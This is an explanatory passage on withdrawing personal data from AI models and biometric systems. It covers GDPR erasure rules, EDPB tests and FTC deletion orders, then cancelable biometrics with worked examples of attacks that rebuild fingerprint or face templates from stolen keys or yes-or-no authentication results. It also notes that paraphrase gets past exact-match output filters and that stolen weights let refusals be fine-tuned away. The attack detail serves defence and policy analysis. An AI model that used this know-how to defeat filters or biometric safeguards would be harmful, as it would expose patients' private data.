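An exact-match filter compares strings of characters, so the rule about Anna Berg and tuberculosis would let through "A. Berg has TB", a German translation, or a sentence about the 36-year-old who takes isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug. The hospital can add these to its list, but an attacker can always ask for another wording.

In 2022, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from producing long passages of its training text verbatim. The model still produced near-copies, for example with different spacing or capital letters. A near-copy of a novel may be less of a problem than an exact copy, but even a paraphrase of a diagnosis fully discloses it.

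A filter can instead check the meaning of an answer and block any statement about a named person's health. The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends general rules of this kind over blacklists, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Such a rule needs no list of patients, so it doesn't single anyone out. It would make a public chatbot only slightly less useful. But it would make a hospital assistant nearly useless to doctors, who need to discuss their own patients' health with it.

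### Limiting who can ask

Query limits reduce the risk from repeated sampling. Suppose a secret has a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 queries, like the weaker leaks among the Enron email addresses. If the hospital allows each user 100 queries, one user's chance of seeing it falls to about 0.7%. A hundred users working together would bring the chance back to 50%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the hospital checks who opens an account.

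The hospital gets better protection by limiting access to the doctors who treat a patient. But all these controls are outside the model's weights. An employee who copies the weights onto a disk can run the model without the filter or the query limit, and can fine-tune away any refusals.

### One record in four models

A hospital that publishes its model gives everyone a copy of it. In *Models in the dark* (2026), Grasshoff and three colleagues at Karlstad University in Sweden studied what then happens to a person's legal rights. The title refers to models that other organizations derive from an earlier one without enough transparency for anyone to trace them.

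Suppose the hospital has trained a base model on its notes, including Anna's, and published the weights. When she asks for erasure, the hospital retrains the model without her record and replaces its own copy. This deals with only the first of four models that may contain her diagnosis.

A chain of clinics downloaded the hospital's old weights a year ago and fine-tuned them on its own letters. Fine-tuning often leaves earlier memorized text in place, as the test on clinical guidelines showed, and changes to the hospital's copy don't affect the clinics' version. The clinics would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the hospital's new weights, but they may have deleted the training data they need.

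The third model belongs to a start-up that distilled the clinics' version, training a smaller model to imitate its answers. Anna's diagnosis could have passed into the smaller model if it influenced any of those answers. The start-up has never held the hospital's weights. Grasshoff and colleagues note that organizations in such chains typically know nothing about others more than one step away, so the hospital may not know the start-up exists.

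Finally, a student keeps the original weights on a laptop. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so the student may have no duty to Anna.

The hospital's legal duties depend on how it released the model. If it only offered the model as a service, it has one copy to update. If it gave the weights to known recipients, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL would also expect the hospital to send them the new version and, if necessary, bind them by contract to use it. If the hospital published the weights, Article 17(2) requires it only to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model, and people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than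 a billion times.

One proposal is that published models could include an update mechanism, as other software does. This would help with cooperative users, but anyone who holds the weights can switch it off. Releasing a corrected version would also let holders of the old one compare the two.

### What the GDPR requires of a trained model

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or certain research. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw consent and the organization has no other legal basis, or when the organization processed the data unlawfully. This right also has exceptions, such as a legal duty to keep the data. A hospital that must keep medical charts for years can therefore refuse to erase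 Anna's chart, but that duty does not require it to keep her record in a model.

These articles apply to the weights only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on how to read the GDPR, set out a test for this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model counts as anonymous if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

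The family-practice model, which revealed diagnoses to anyone with a patient's appointment details, would almost certainly fail the test. The models in the Munich study could fail too, because the test covers "any data subject" and a few patients in that study were highly vulnerable.

The EDPB notes that measures such as output filters may lower the chance of obtaining data through queries without affecting direct extraction by someone who has the model, so they can help with only half of the legal test. It also warns that successful testing against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The opinion allows regulators to test an internal model less strictly than a public one, since fewer people can access it.

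A regulator can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as that is proportionate. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation and that the earlier violation doesn't make later use unlawful.

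Whether Anna can insist on retraining is unsettled. Grasshoff and colleagues quote legal scholars who find a basis for it in Article 17, because retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee. They also quote CNIL, which says that a developer may in principle reject the request because retraining costs so much. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL requires robust filters instead. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* also mentions telling people before they consent that erasure from the model will not be possible.

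A developer can also argue that it can't identify Anna in the weights. Grasshoff and colleagues call this a potentially dangerous loophole. It gives developers a reason not to look, and a company that received only the weights may have no training records to check them against.

### The draft rules on anonymous data

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which will replace guidance from 2014. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the wording may still change.

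Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it contains no combination of attributes unique to one person, if nobody can link it to other data about the same person, and if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that detailed genomic profiles are especially likely to fail the first criterion. The third matters most for trained models, which seldom contain separate records. The EDPB describes how someone could prompt a model with what they already know about a person to learn something new, and treats this as a violation if the inference is meaningful.

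An inference is meaningful if it could affect the person's rights or interests and depends on the original data rather than on general knowledge. One way to test that dependence is to compare the results with and without the person's data. Let $D$ be a dataset, $D'$ the same dataset without anything relating to John Smith, and $A$ the process that turns a dataset into the supposedly anonymous result. If $A(D)$ and $A(D')$ support the same inference about Smith, the inference doesn't come from his data. When $A$ is model training, this is the comparison with a retrained model that separates memorization from learning.

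The draft also counts partners, neighbors and colleagues, who often know about an appointment, among the people who might identify a hospital patient. Under the draft, a contract that forbids identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and an attack that succeeds against a single person is enough, provided the attacker can tell with sufficient confidence which result is right. That condition would excuse a model whose true disclosures can't be reliably told apart from its wrong guesses, but not one that named HIV only for patients who had it.

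Data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what each can find out. It can also stop being anonymous as attacks improve, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make those attacks cheaper. A hospital that keeps its model in-house can then retrain it or shut it down, but one that has published the weights, relying on an assessment that was correct at the time, can do very little.

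EU lawmakers are also considering a rule that would accept suppression in some cases. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law, would let developers process sensitive data left over in AI training sets or models under certain conditions. Developers would have to remove any such data they found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it from being used in outputs or reaching third parties, according to the wording reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026). In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for the scope of this exception to be clarified, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. For a model behind a website, the rule would make a good filter legally sufficient. It is hard to see how the developer of a published model could comply without removal, because third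 parties already have the weights.

### Whether weights contain personal data

California's AB 1008, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, takes a position close to the EDPB's. It amended the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. Consumers' deletion rights can therefore apply to a model. The law helps hospital patients less than it seems to, because the act exempts medical information that health privacy laws already cover.

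Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, because training cuts text into tokens and turns the relations between them into numbers. Under this view, people could still demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

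*LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a paper for the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that recent large models continue a test passage from their training data verbatim in only about 1–4% of cases, and that the people most exposed tend to be those whose details appear on many web pages. Stout argues that US federal law holds particular kinds of organizations, such as hospitals and credit bureaus, liable for disclosing or misusing information, and that no major federal statute treats a model's parameters as stored records. If weights did count as personal data, anyone who kept a copy of a popular model could face duties toward millions of strangers.

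He describes the 604 passages that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 as about 0.1% of more than 600,000 outputs. That percentage is a minimum, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the outputs. They chose those as likely copies, and about a third were memorized. A rate per output also doesn't measure the risk to one patient whom an attacker has singled out.

The argument from tokens does not show that weights contain no personal data. A compressed file contains no readable names either, but it still holds them if a program can restore them. Stout's position is stronger for general models trained on the web, which probably contain nothing recoverable about most private patients. The family-practice experiment shows that this is not true of a model trained repeatedly on identified notes. Since both kinds of model exist, the EDPB's case-by-case test fits the evidence better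 than a rule that weights always or never contain personal data.

Liability for disclosure is also a weak protection for permanent secrets, because it applies only after someone has read them. Stout accepts that disclosure can occur through paraphrase or translation, and that a hospital could break health privacy law through a model's outputs. Treating the weights as personal data would let Anna act before her secret is disclosed.

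### When a regulator orders deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models without deciding whether the weights contained anyone's data. In a 2021 case, it alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had used millions of faces from customers' photos to develop face recognition, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The final order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

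A similar order followed in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to delete any algorithms derived from the data and pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023, the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its face recognition images and the algorithms built with them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

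The companies had to delete what they had made from the data because they had obtained or used it improperly. The FTC didn't have to show that any model had memorized a face. Under the same approach, a patient wouldn't need to find her record in the weights, and the model couldn't leak it once deleted.

What else the Everalbum order achieved is less clear. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and was selling face recognition to other businesses. It said its newest model used no photos from Ever, so it could give up the older models and stay in the market. The order bound the company but did not affect what anyone had already learned from its products. The main evidence of deletion was the company's sworn statement. This remedy also requires a violation, so it does not help a patient whose hospital trained its model lawfully and then had a leak.

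### When relatives disagree

Suppose Anna wants her DNA out of a biobank's model, but her brother wants his to stay because he hopes the research will help him. The GDPR gives each of them rights over data that relates to them, and the same stretch of DNA can relate to both, but it doesn't rank their wishes. Under the EDPB's draft, information about one person also relates to a relative if someone is likely to use it to evaluate the relative, or if processing it could lead to the relative being treated differently.

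Iceland's Supreme Court accepted a claim of this kind in 2003. A woman objected to the transfer of her dead father's medical records to a national health database. The court ruled that she couldn't act on his behalf, but that she had an interest of her own, because others could infer information about her from his hereditary characteristics.

That case involved a dead man who could no longer object or consent. When both siblings are alive, the fairest starting point is for each to decide about their own record. Anna's withdrawal would affect her brother only by making the model slightly less accurate, whereas removing his record at her request would end his participation. If every relative had a veto, few people could join a biobank, since most have many cousins. But keeping her brother's record leaves about half of Anna's DNA in the training data. She would have a stronger claim against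 a particular use, such as an insurer querying the model to estimate her risk.

The comparison in the EDPB's draft has the same difficulty. $D'$ must leave out everything relating to the person. If this means only Anna's own record, a model that infers her gene variant from her brother's DNA passes the test. If it also means her brother's record, the model may fail, and the biobank would have to treat it as containing Anna's personal data even though she never took part. The draft doesn't cover family DNA, so the biobank has to decide which reading to use.

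### What anti-discrimination law can repair

The law can still forbid people to act on a genetic secret after it has leaked. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility, and bars employers with at least 15 workers from using it in hiring, firing and other employment decisions. Relatives' test results and family medical history count as a person's own genetic information, so the Act would protect Anna even if the leak came from her brother's record.

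The act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where insurers would especially value knowing that someone has a high risk of Alzheimer's disease. Canada's broader 2017 law prohibits anyone from demanding genetic test results as a condition of a contract, and from using them without written consent.

These laws can undo some of the harm. A worker who proves discrimination may get back a job and lost wages, though US law limits other damages to $300,000 even against the largest employers. But discrimination is hard to prove, because an employer can query a leaked model in private and give some other reason for rejecting an applicant, who may never learn that the model exists.

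Disability law can similarly protect Anna's job if an HIV diagnosis is exposed, but no such law governs what her neighbors think of her. She could seek compensation for the exposure itself. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person's fear that others will misuse leaked data can count as damage under the GDPR. A court would have to decide whether her fear was well founded and how much compensation it warranted.

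## How cancelable biometrics makes a stolen template replaceable

The law can punish people who misuse a stolen fingerprint, but it can't give the owner a new one. Ratha, Connell and Bolle took up this problem at IBM in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001). In their patent on the same idea, *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions with enhanced security*, they compare it with the theft of a credit card, where the bank can cancel the number and issue another. A person whose fingerprint leaks can switch to one of nine other fingers, but there are few or no alternatives to a leaked iris or face. People also use the same finger for the office door, the computer and the cash machine, so a leak from one system affects the others.

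Cancelable biometrics stores only a distorted version of a trait, such as a fingerprint, and a key determines the distortion. If the template is stolen, the service can change the key and make a new template from the same finger.

### Enrollment, theft and reissue

Suppose Anna Berg's clinic checks patients in by fingerprint. When she enrolls, a scanner takes an image of her finger, and software turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The clinic generates a random key for her, uses it to distort the features and stores the result as her template. It then deletes the image and the undistorted features. It stores the key separately, for example on her patient card.

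At her next visit, Anna gives her name and puts her finger on the scanner. The software extracts the features again, distorts them with her key and measures how far the result is from her template. It accepts her if the distance is below a threshold, without ever having to undo the distortion.

If someone steals the templates, the clinic deletes Anna's, retires her key, and draws a new key to make a new template. IBM's abstract of the patent describes scanning the person again at this point, which the clinic must do if it kept no undistorted copy. The stolen template no longer matches anything at the clinic, and it never matched anything at a gym that had enrolled the same finger with a different key.

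The distortion can change either the image or the features. Bolle and colleagues suggest warping a picture of a face, scrambling the order of a voice recording, or moving the points where the ridges of a fingerprint end or split. The result has the same format as an ordinary scan or template. Ratha (2010), in *Performance evaluation of cancelable biometrics*, lists this as an advantage because it keeps the method compatible with existing systems.

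### Why hashing a fingerprint fails

A website makes its scrambled record of a password with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. The same password always gives the same string, but changing one character gives a completely different one.

No two scans of a finger are identical. Anna may press harder or at a different angle, and there may be dust on the glass. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) point out that cryptographic hash functions amplify such small differences by design. The hash of Anna's second scan would have nothing in common with the hash of her first.

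Rounding the features before hashing them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a scan has 512 features and each has a 1% chance of rounding to a different value next time. All 512 would agree in only about 0.6% of scans, so the clinic would turn Anna away almost every time.

With ordinary encryption, the clinic would have to decrypt the template for each comparison, which would expose it. Homomorphic encryption allows the comparison to run on encrypted data, but anyone who gets the decryption key can still recover the original template. Stragapede and colleagues rejected it for aid workers' phones, partly because it takes too much computation and partly because a thief might get the key along with the phone.

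A cancelable distortion therefore has to keep similar scans similar but also be hard to undo. These aims conflict because whatever makes two scans of Anna's finger comparable also gives an attacker information about the finger.

### Four requirements and the international standard

Researchers usually judge these schemes by four requirements. Irreversibility means nobody can reconstruct the trait from the template. Revocability means the service can make a leaked template useless and issue a replacement. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether two templates come from the same person. Preserved accuracy means the protected system makes about as few mistakes as an unprotected one.

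The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (second edition, 2022), uses "revocability" more narrowly, for the ability to stop a particular template from working. It uses "renewability" for the ability to make new, unlinkable templates from the same trait.

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) attributes all four requirements, including accuracy, to the standard, but accuracy is not among the standard's defined terms. Under its definition of renewability, the new templates can be used to recognize the person, but the definition sets no limit on errors. Stragapede and colleagues cite a companion standard on performance testing for their accuracy requirement.

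Irreversibility, by definition, requires that nobody can use the template to determine "any information" about the original data. A working template can hardly meet this requirement if the attacker also has the key, because the attacker can at least test whether a given face matches. Researchers therefore usually measure how often an attacker can approximate the original closely enough to pass as its owner.

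### A distortion small enough to check by hand

Teoh and Yuang (2007), in *Cancelable Biometrics Realization With Multispace Random Projections*, describe a distortion that depends on both the trait and a second factor. In a simple version of random projection, the key is a table of random numbers. The software multiplies the features by each row of the table, adds up the products and keeps only the sign of the total. If $x$ is the list of features and $r_i$ is row $i$ of the key, then bit $i$ of the template is

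$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i \cdot x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Anna's finger has the features $(0.8, -0.3, 0.5)$, and key A has the rows $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $(0, 0.6, -0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. The first row gives $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.3) = 0.24$, which is positive, so the first bit is 1. The other rows give −0.58 and 0.82, so her template is 101. (Practical schemes often make the rows perpendicular to one another, a step that this example leaves out.)

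At her next visit, the scanner reads $(0.75, -0.25, 0.55)$. After a theft, the clinic replaces key A with key B, whose rows are $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$.

| Scan and key | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan, key A | 0.24 | −0.58 | 0.82 | 101 |
| Second scan, key A | 0.25 | −0.59 | 0.75 | 101 |
| First scan, key B | −0.72 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 011 |

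The second scan changes every total slightly but none of the signs, so it still matches. The new key changes two of the three bits, so the old template no longer matches. A real template has many more bits, and a few totals close to zero will change sign between scans, so the system has to accept templates that differ in a small share of their bits.

### Hiding a key behind the trait

In 1999, Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed a different solution, fuzzy commitment. It uses the trait to hide a random key and an error-correcting code to correct for differences between scans. Such a code adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. The simplest code repeats each bit three times and takes the majority value.

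Suppose Anna's scan gives the bits 101100 and the clinic draws the random key 10. The code turns the key into 111000. The clinic compares the two strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

$$101100 \oplus 111000 = 010100$$

It stores 010100 and a hash of the key, then deletes the scan and the key.

At the next visit, the scanner reads 101110, which differs from the first scan by one bit. Combining this with the stored string gives $101110 \oplus 010100 = 111010$. The majority bit is 1 in the first group of three and 0 in the second, so the software recovers the key 10, and its hash matches. A stranger whose finger gives 011011 would produce 001111, which decodes to the wrong key, 01.

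The clinic needs the key at every visit if it uses a keyed distortion, and it has to compare two templates that may differ a little. With fuzzy commitment, the clinic uses a scan of Anna's finger to recover the key, so she doesn't have to carry anything. The clinic can check the recovered key with an ordinary hash because the error-correcting code has already removed the errors. It can also use the key for something else, such as decrypting her file. To replace a stolen record, the clinic draws a new random key and scans her finger again.

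Real systems use longer strings and stronger codes. Feng Hao and colleagues, for example, bound 140-bit keys to 2,048-bit descriptions of the iris.

*Secure Biometrics* (2013), an overview of the field, says fuzzy commitment offers information-theoretic guarantees. These hold however much computing power an attacker has, but they depend on how unpredictable the trait is. In the small example, the stored string 010100 narrows the 64 possible scans to four, one for each two-bit key. A thief can hash all four keys, see which one matches and work out Anna's scan. Nobody can try every 140-bit key, but if some scans are much more common than others, a thief can try those first. Stragapede and colleagues count fuzzy commitment among hash-based schemes and cite work showing that the irreversibility and unlinkability of such schemes are fragile in some cases.

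### When the thief has the key

Many accuracy figures for cancelable biometrics assume that impostors don't have their victims' keys. That assumption is risky if a phone holds both the keys and the templates. Stragapede and colleagues, who include staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, cite Afghanistan, where the Taliban used biometric devices left behind by the US Army to identify people who had ties to it.

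They tested a distortion called PolyProtect. A neural network first turns a picture of a face into an embedding of 512 numbers. PolyProtect takes these in small groups and replaces each group $v_1, \dots, v_m$ with a single number:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, v_i^{e_i}$$

The coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and exponents $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are the person's key. Neighboring groups can overlap, and the more they overlap, the longer the template is and the more information it keeps.

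The tests used photographs of 942 people in Ethiopia and fingerprints of 119 people in Ghana. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one. Random guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover different amounts of overlap.

| System | Faces | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1.35% | 40.21% |
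| PolyProtect, key secret | 0.45–0.83% | 6.19–7.13% |
| PolyProtect, impostor has the victim's key | 1.26–2.25% | 39.95–41.73% |

Giving each person a different secret key pushes different people's templates further apart, which is why PolyProtect seems to make recognition more accurate than no protection. The effect was clearest in the fingerprint system, where the error rate fell from 40% to about 6% with secret keys and returned to 40% when impostors had them. With secret keys, that system was mostly checking who had the key rather than whose fingerprint it was.

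Stragapede and colleagues took the fingerprint network from another project and did not adapt it to scans from dusty field equipment, so their results don't show that fingerprints are useless. The face system still worked fairly well after the theft of a key. At a threshold that lets in one stranger in 10,000, the unprotected system accepted the right person 94.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the protected system with stolen keys and no overlap.

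A scheme's accuracy with stolen keys is therefore the fairer test of whether it preserves the accuracy of the trait. Accuracy with secret keys measures both the trait and the key, so it is useful only if the key is likely to stay secret.

### Getting close enough to the original

A thief who has both the template and the key can also try to reconstruct the trait. In the random projection example, infinitely many sets of features give 101 under key A, so nobody can tell which one is Anna's, but the thief needs only one that is close enough.

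The features $(1, 0, 1)$, for instance, also give 101, and under key B they also give 011. The cosine of the angle between them and Anna's features is 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. If the thief can feed features directly into the clinic's software, this guess will pass even after the clinic replaces Anna's key.

In 2010, Abhishek Nagar, Karthik Nandakumar and Anil Jain found weaknesses of this kind in two well-known schemes. In BioHashing, which combines random projection with a binary template, an attacker could recover a close approximation of the original features. In a scheme from *Generating cancelable fingerprint templates*, an attacker could find a different input that gave the same template. The researchers argued that a security analysis should consider how hard it is to find any input that produces the template, as well as how hard it is to recover the original.

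PolyProtect shows that a mathematical argument for irreversibility can be misleading. With groups of five and no overlap, it reduces 512 numbers to 103, so an attacker has 103 equations for 512 unknowns and no unique solution. Stragapede and colleagues, using groups of seven, still had a program search for an embedding whose distorted version was close to the stolen template. The search never succeeded when neighboring groups shared three numbers or fewer, but at a threshold that lets in one stranger in 1,000, it succeeded 34.6% of the time when they shared five and 98.2% when they shared six.

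Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) then improved the search in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*. Face recognition systems usually compare the directions of two embeddings and ignore their lengths, so the new program tried to match only the direction. With random keys, groups of five and the same threshold, it found an embedding that would pass as the victim's in 68.5% to 100% of attempts, even with no overlap.

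The two studies used different settings, and Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues gave their attacker some statistical information about the faces under attack, which a real thief wouldn't have. But the new search also got closer than the old one on the same templates, so the earlier success rates of zero were partly due to a weak attack.

The defense tests whether each template can be reversed before a thief tries to do so. The program draws a random key, distorts the embedding with it, and tries to reverse the result. If it succeeds, it discards the key and draws another. This cut the attacker's success rate to at most 4.4%.

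The safer keys made recognition less accurate. With the setting that Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues recommend, in which neighboring groups share three numbers, the rate of rejecting the right person rose from 0.1% to 1.4% on studio photographs. On pictures of drivers taken inside a car, it rose from 1.1% to 5.8% with one recognition network and from 1.1% to 8.5% with another. Finding a good key for a studio photograph with the first network took about 30 minutes and 442 failed keys on average. Key selection also tests each key against only one kind of attack, so a better search might succeed where this one failed, as has already happened once.

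### Combining several templates of one person

Replacing a template repeatedly can help a thief who steals each version, because each one gives different information about the same trait. In the random projection example, a thief who has key A and the template 101 can narrow Anna's features down to about 11% of all possible directions. If the thief also has key B and the template 011, this falls to about 8%.

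The same happens with PolyProtect. With groups of seven and no overlap, one template gives the attacker 74 equations for 512 unknowns. Seven templates made from the same embedding give 518 equations, more than the number of unknowns. Stragapede and colleagues combined templates in this way and found that reconstruction was more likely to succeed with more templates. If a clinic scans Anna again for each new template, the embedding changes slightly and the equations become less consistent. That should make the attack harder, but the scans still have to be similar enough for recognition to work.

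Fuzzy commitment has a related problem. Suppose the clinic replaces Anna's key 10 with 01, which the code turns into 000111. If her scan is the same as before, the new stored string is $101100 \oplus 000111 = 101011$. A thief who combines the old and new strings gets

$$010100 \oplus 101011 = 111111$$

The scan cancels out and leaves a valid string of the code, with three identical bits in each group. Two unrelated records would give a valid string only one time in 16, so the thief can suspect that both records belong to the same person without knowing either key. Real scans differ slightly, so the result would only be close to a valid string.

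PolyProtect's templates are harder to link than unprotected ones. On a scale from 0 (unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable), Stragapede and colleagues measured 0.757 for unprotected face templates and about 0.078 for protected ones. But this test compares the templates without reversing them. A thief with the keys could reverse two templates and then compare the recovered faces.

### Learning a face from yes-or-no answers

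An attacker may not need to steal a template. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, rebuilt face templates using only a system's decisions to accept or reject. They assume the attacker can use the network that produces the embeddings and can submit any list of numbers in place of a scan.

Suppose a system accepts every embedding within a distance $T$ of Anna's, so the accepted embeddings fill a sphere centered on hers. An attacker submits other people's faces until the system wrongly accepts one. If it accepts one stranger in 100, this takes about 100 attempts. Starting from that face's embedding, the attacker moves in a random direction to a point outside the sphere, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the last accepted point and the last rejected one. After 20 tests, the attacker has a point almost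 exactly on the sphere's surface.

In two dimensions, three points on a circle are enough to find its center. In 512 dimensions, it takes 513 points. If $f$ is Anna's embedding and $q_i$ is a point on the surface, then $\|f - q_i\|^2 = T^2$. Subtracting the equation for one point from the equation for another removes both $T$ and the squared length of $f$:

$$2 f \cdot (q_j - q_i) = \|q_j\|^2 - \|q_i\|^2$$

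This leaves 512 linear equations, which a computer solves almost immediately. The whole attack takes about $100 + 20 \times 513 = 10{,}360$ attempts.

Rahimi and colleagues then used an image generator to turn the recovered embeddings into pictures of faces. The same recognition network matched at least 99% of these pictures to the original photographs. In a follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman reduced the number of attempts to about 2,000 by using a model of what faces usually look like to fill in missing information.

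The first study tested encrypted templates, which preserve distances between embeddings. Rahimi and colleagues expect similar results for any protection that keeps recognition accurate. But a keyed distortion can change the shape of the accepted region, so an attacker might need a different calculation. If Anna has to bring her key on a card, an attacker without the card can't start the attack. The attack is more worrying if the system looks up her key automatically when someone types her name.

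Limiting attempts is a simple defense. At five a day, 2,000 attempts would take 400 days. The clinic should count all attempts, not just failures in a row, because the system accepts many of the attacker's midpoints.

Changing the recognition network is less reliable. *Deep CNN Face Matchers* proposes keeping a set of equally capable networks and moving a person to another one after a theft. The new network produces different embeddings, so the old template stops matching. But a picture of a face can work with any network. When Rahimi and colleagues tested their reconstructed faces against a different photograph of the victim and a different network, 33.6% to 80% still passed, depending on the networks and the threshold. An attacker who has rebuilt Anna's face could therefore have a good chance of getting past the replacement network.

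### What a new key revokes

The system can replace Anna's stored template by using a new key. The old template then no longer opens her account, and a thief without the keys should find it hard to link her old record to her new one. This repairs most of the damage if the thief has only the templates.

A new key doesn't protect her against someone who has copied the trait itself. If a thief lifts her fingerprint from a glass and makes a rubber copy, the clinic's scanner reads the copy and the software applies the current key, just as it would for Anna. In the random projection example, anyone with the features $(0.8, -0.3, 0.5)$ gets 101 under key A and 011 under key B. To stop this thief, the clinic has to check that the finger is alive or ask for a second proof of identity.

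*Secure Biometrics* defines a privacy breach as an attacker learning some or all of the victim's biometric, and treats it as separate from a security breach. Either can happen without the other. A new key can end a thief's access to an account, but the thief keeps any information already learned about the victim's face. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues note that software can estimate a person's sex, race and age from an unprotected embedding. A thief who has already recovered Anna's embedding from her old template can still make these estimates after she gets a new one.

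The clinic also has to distort the scans before the theft. A new key has no effect on undistorted scans that have already leaked, or on a model trained on them.

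## Building models from which a person's data can be withdrawn

A clinic can replace Anna Berg's fingerprint template because it prepared for a theft when it enrolled her. A hospital could similarly prepare before it trains a model on her records. The four requirements for protected templates are a useful test of such designs, but they apply to trained models only by analogy. The designers of the systems below describe them as encryption, unlearning or ways to share data, not as cancelable biometrics.

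| Requirement | Protected template | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Nobody can reconstruct the finger from the template | Nobody can extract a patient's record from the weights |
| Revocability | A new key makes a stolen template useless | The hospital can make a patient's record useless in a stolen model |
| Unlinkability | Nobody can tell that two templates come from one finger | Nobody can tell that two models learned from one patient |
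| Preserved accuracy | The system still recognizes the right person | The model predicts as well as one trained on the original records |

Revocability is the hardest of these requirements for a model to meet. Changing the key stops a stolen template from working because the thief needs the clinic's system to accept it. But a thief can run a stolen model on their own computer, where nothing the clinic changes will affect it.

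### Why a model needs the meaning of a record

A fingerprint system only has to determine whether two fingerprints match, so the template it stores can be a meaningless string. A medical model, however, has to learn that a cough and weight loss can point to tuberculosis. A distortion that hides a patient's diagnosis from everyone who sees the training data also hides it from the training program.

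Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, proved a version of this conflict. In instance encoding, a data owner distorts each record and releases the results for others to train ordinary models on. Suppose a hospital releases encoded X-rays that are good enough to train models to answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 50. An attacker has two X-rays, one of them Anna's, and wants to know which one produced a certain encoding. The attacker picks 50 questions whose answers differ between the two X-rays and has the models answer them from the encoding. Even if each model is right only 60% of the time, a majority vote over all 50 picks the right X-ray about 92% of the time, provided the models' errors are independent.

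Carlini and colleagues proved that if the hospital designs its encoding to serve only one question, either an attacker can still tell apart the encodings of patients with the same answer, or someone could build an almost perfect classifier for that question. Few diagnoses allow such a classifier. These proofs are about telling records apart, which is easier than reconstructing them.

### Replacing names with keyed codes

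The simplest design hides who a record is about and leaves the medicine readable. Take this invented note:

> Anna Berg, 36, harpist in the city orchestra. Seen on 4 March 2019 with a cough and weight loss. Diagnosis: tuberculosis.

Before training, the hospital feeds Anna's name and a secret key into a function that returns a code, and writes the code in place of her name:

> P7F3, 36, harpist in the city orchestra. Seen on 4 March 2019 with a cough and weight loss. Diagnosis: tuberculosis.

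All of a patient's notes get the same code in place of her name, so the model can still learn how an illness develops from one visit to the next. The function that generates the code needs a secret key. Otherwise, anyone could run every name in a phone book through it and look for the one that produces her code, P7F3.

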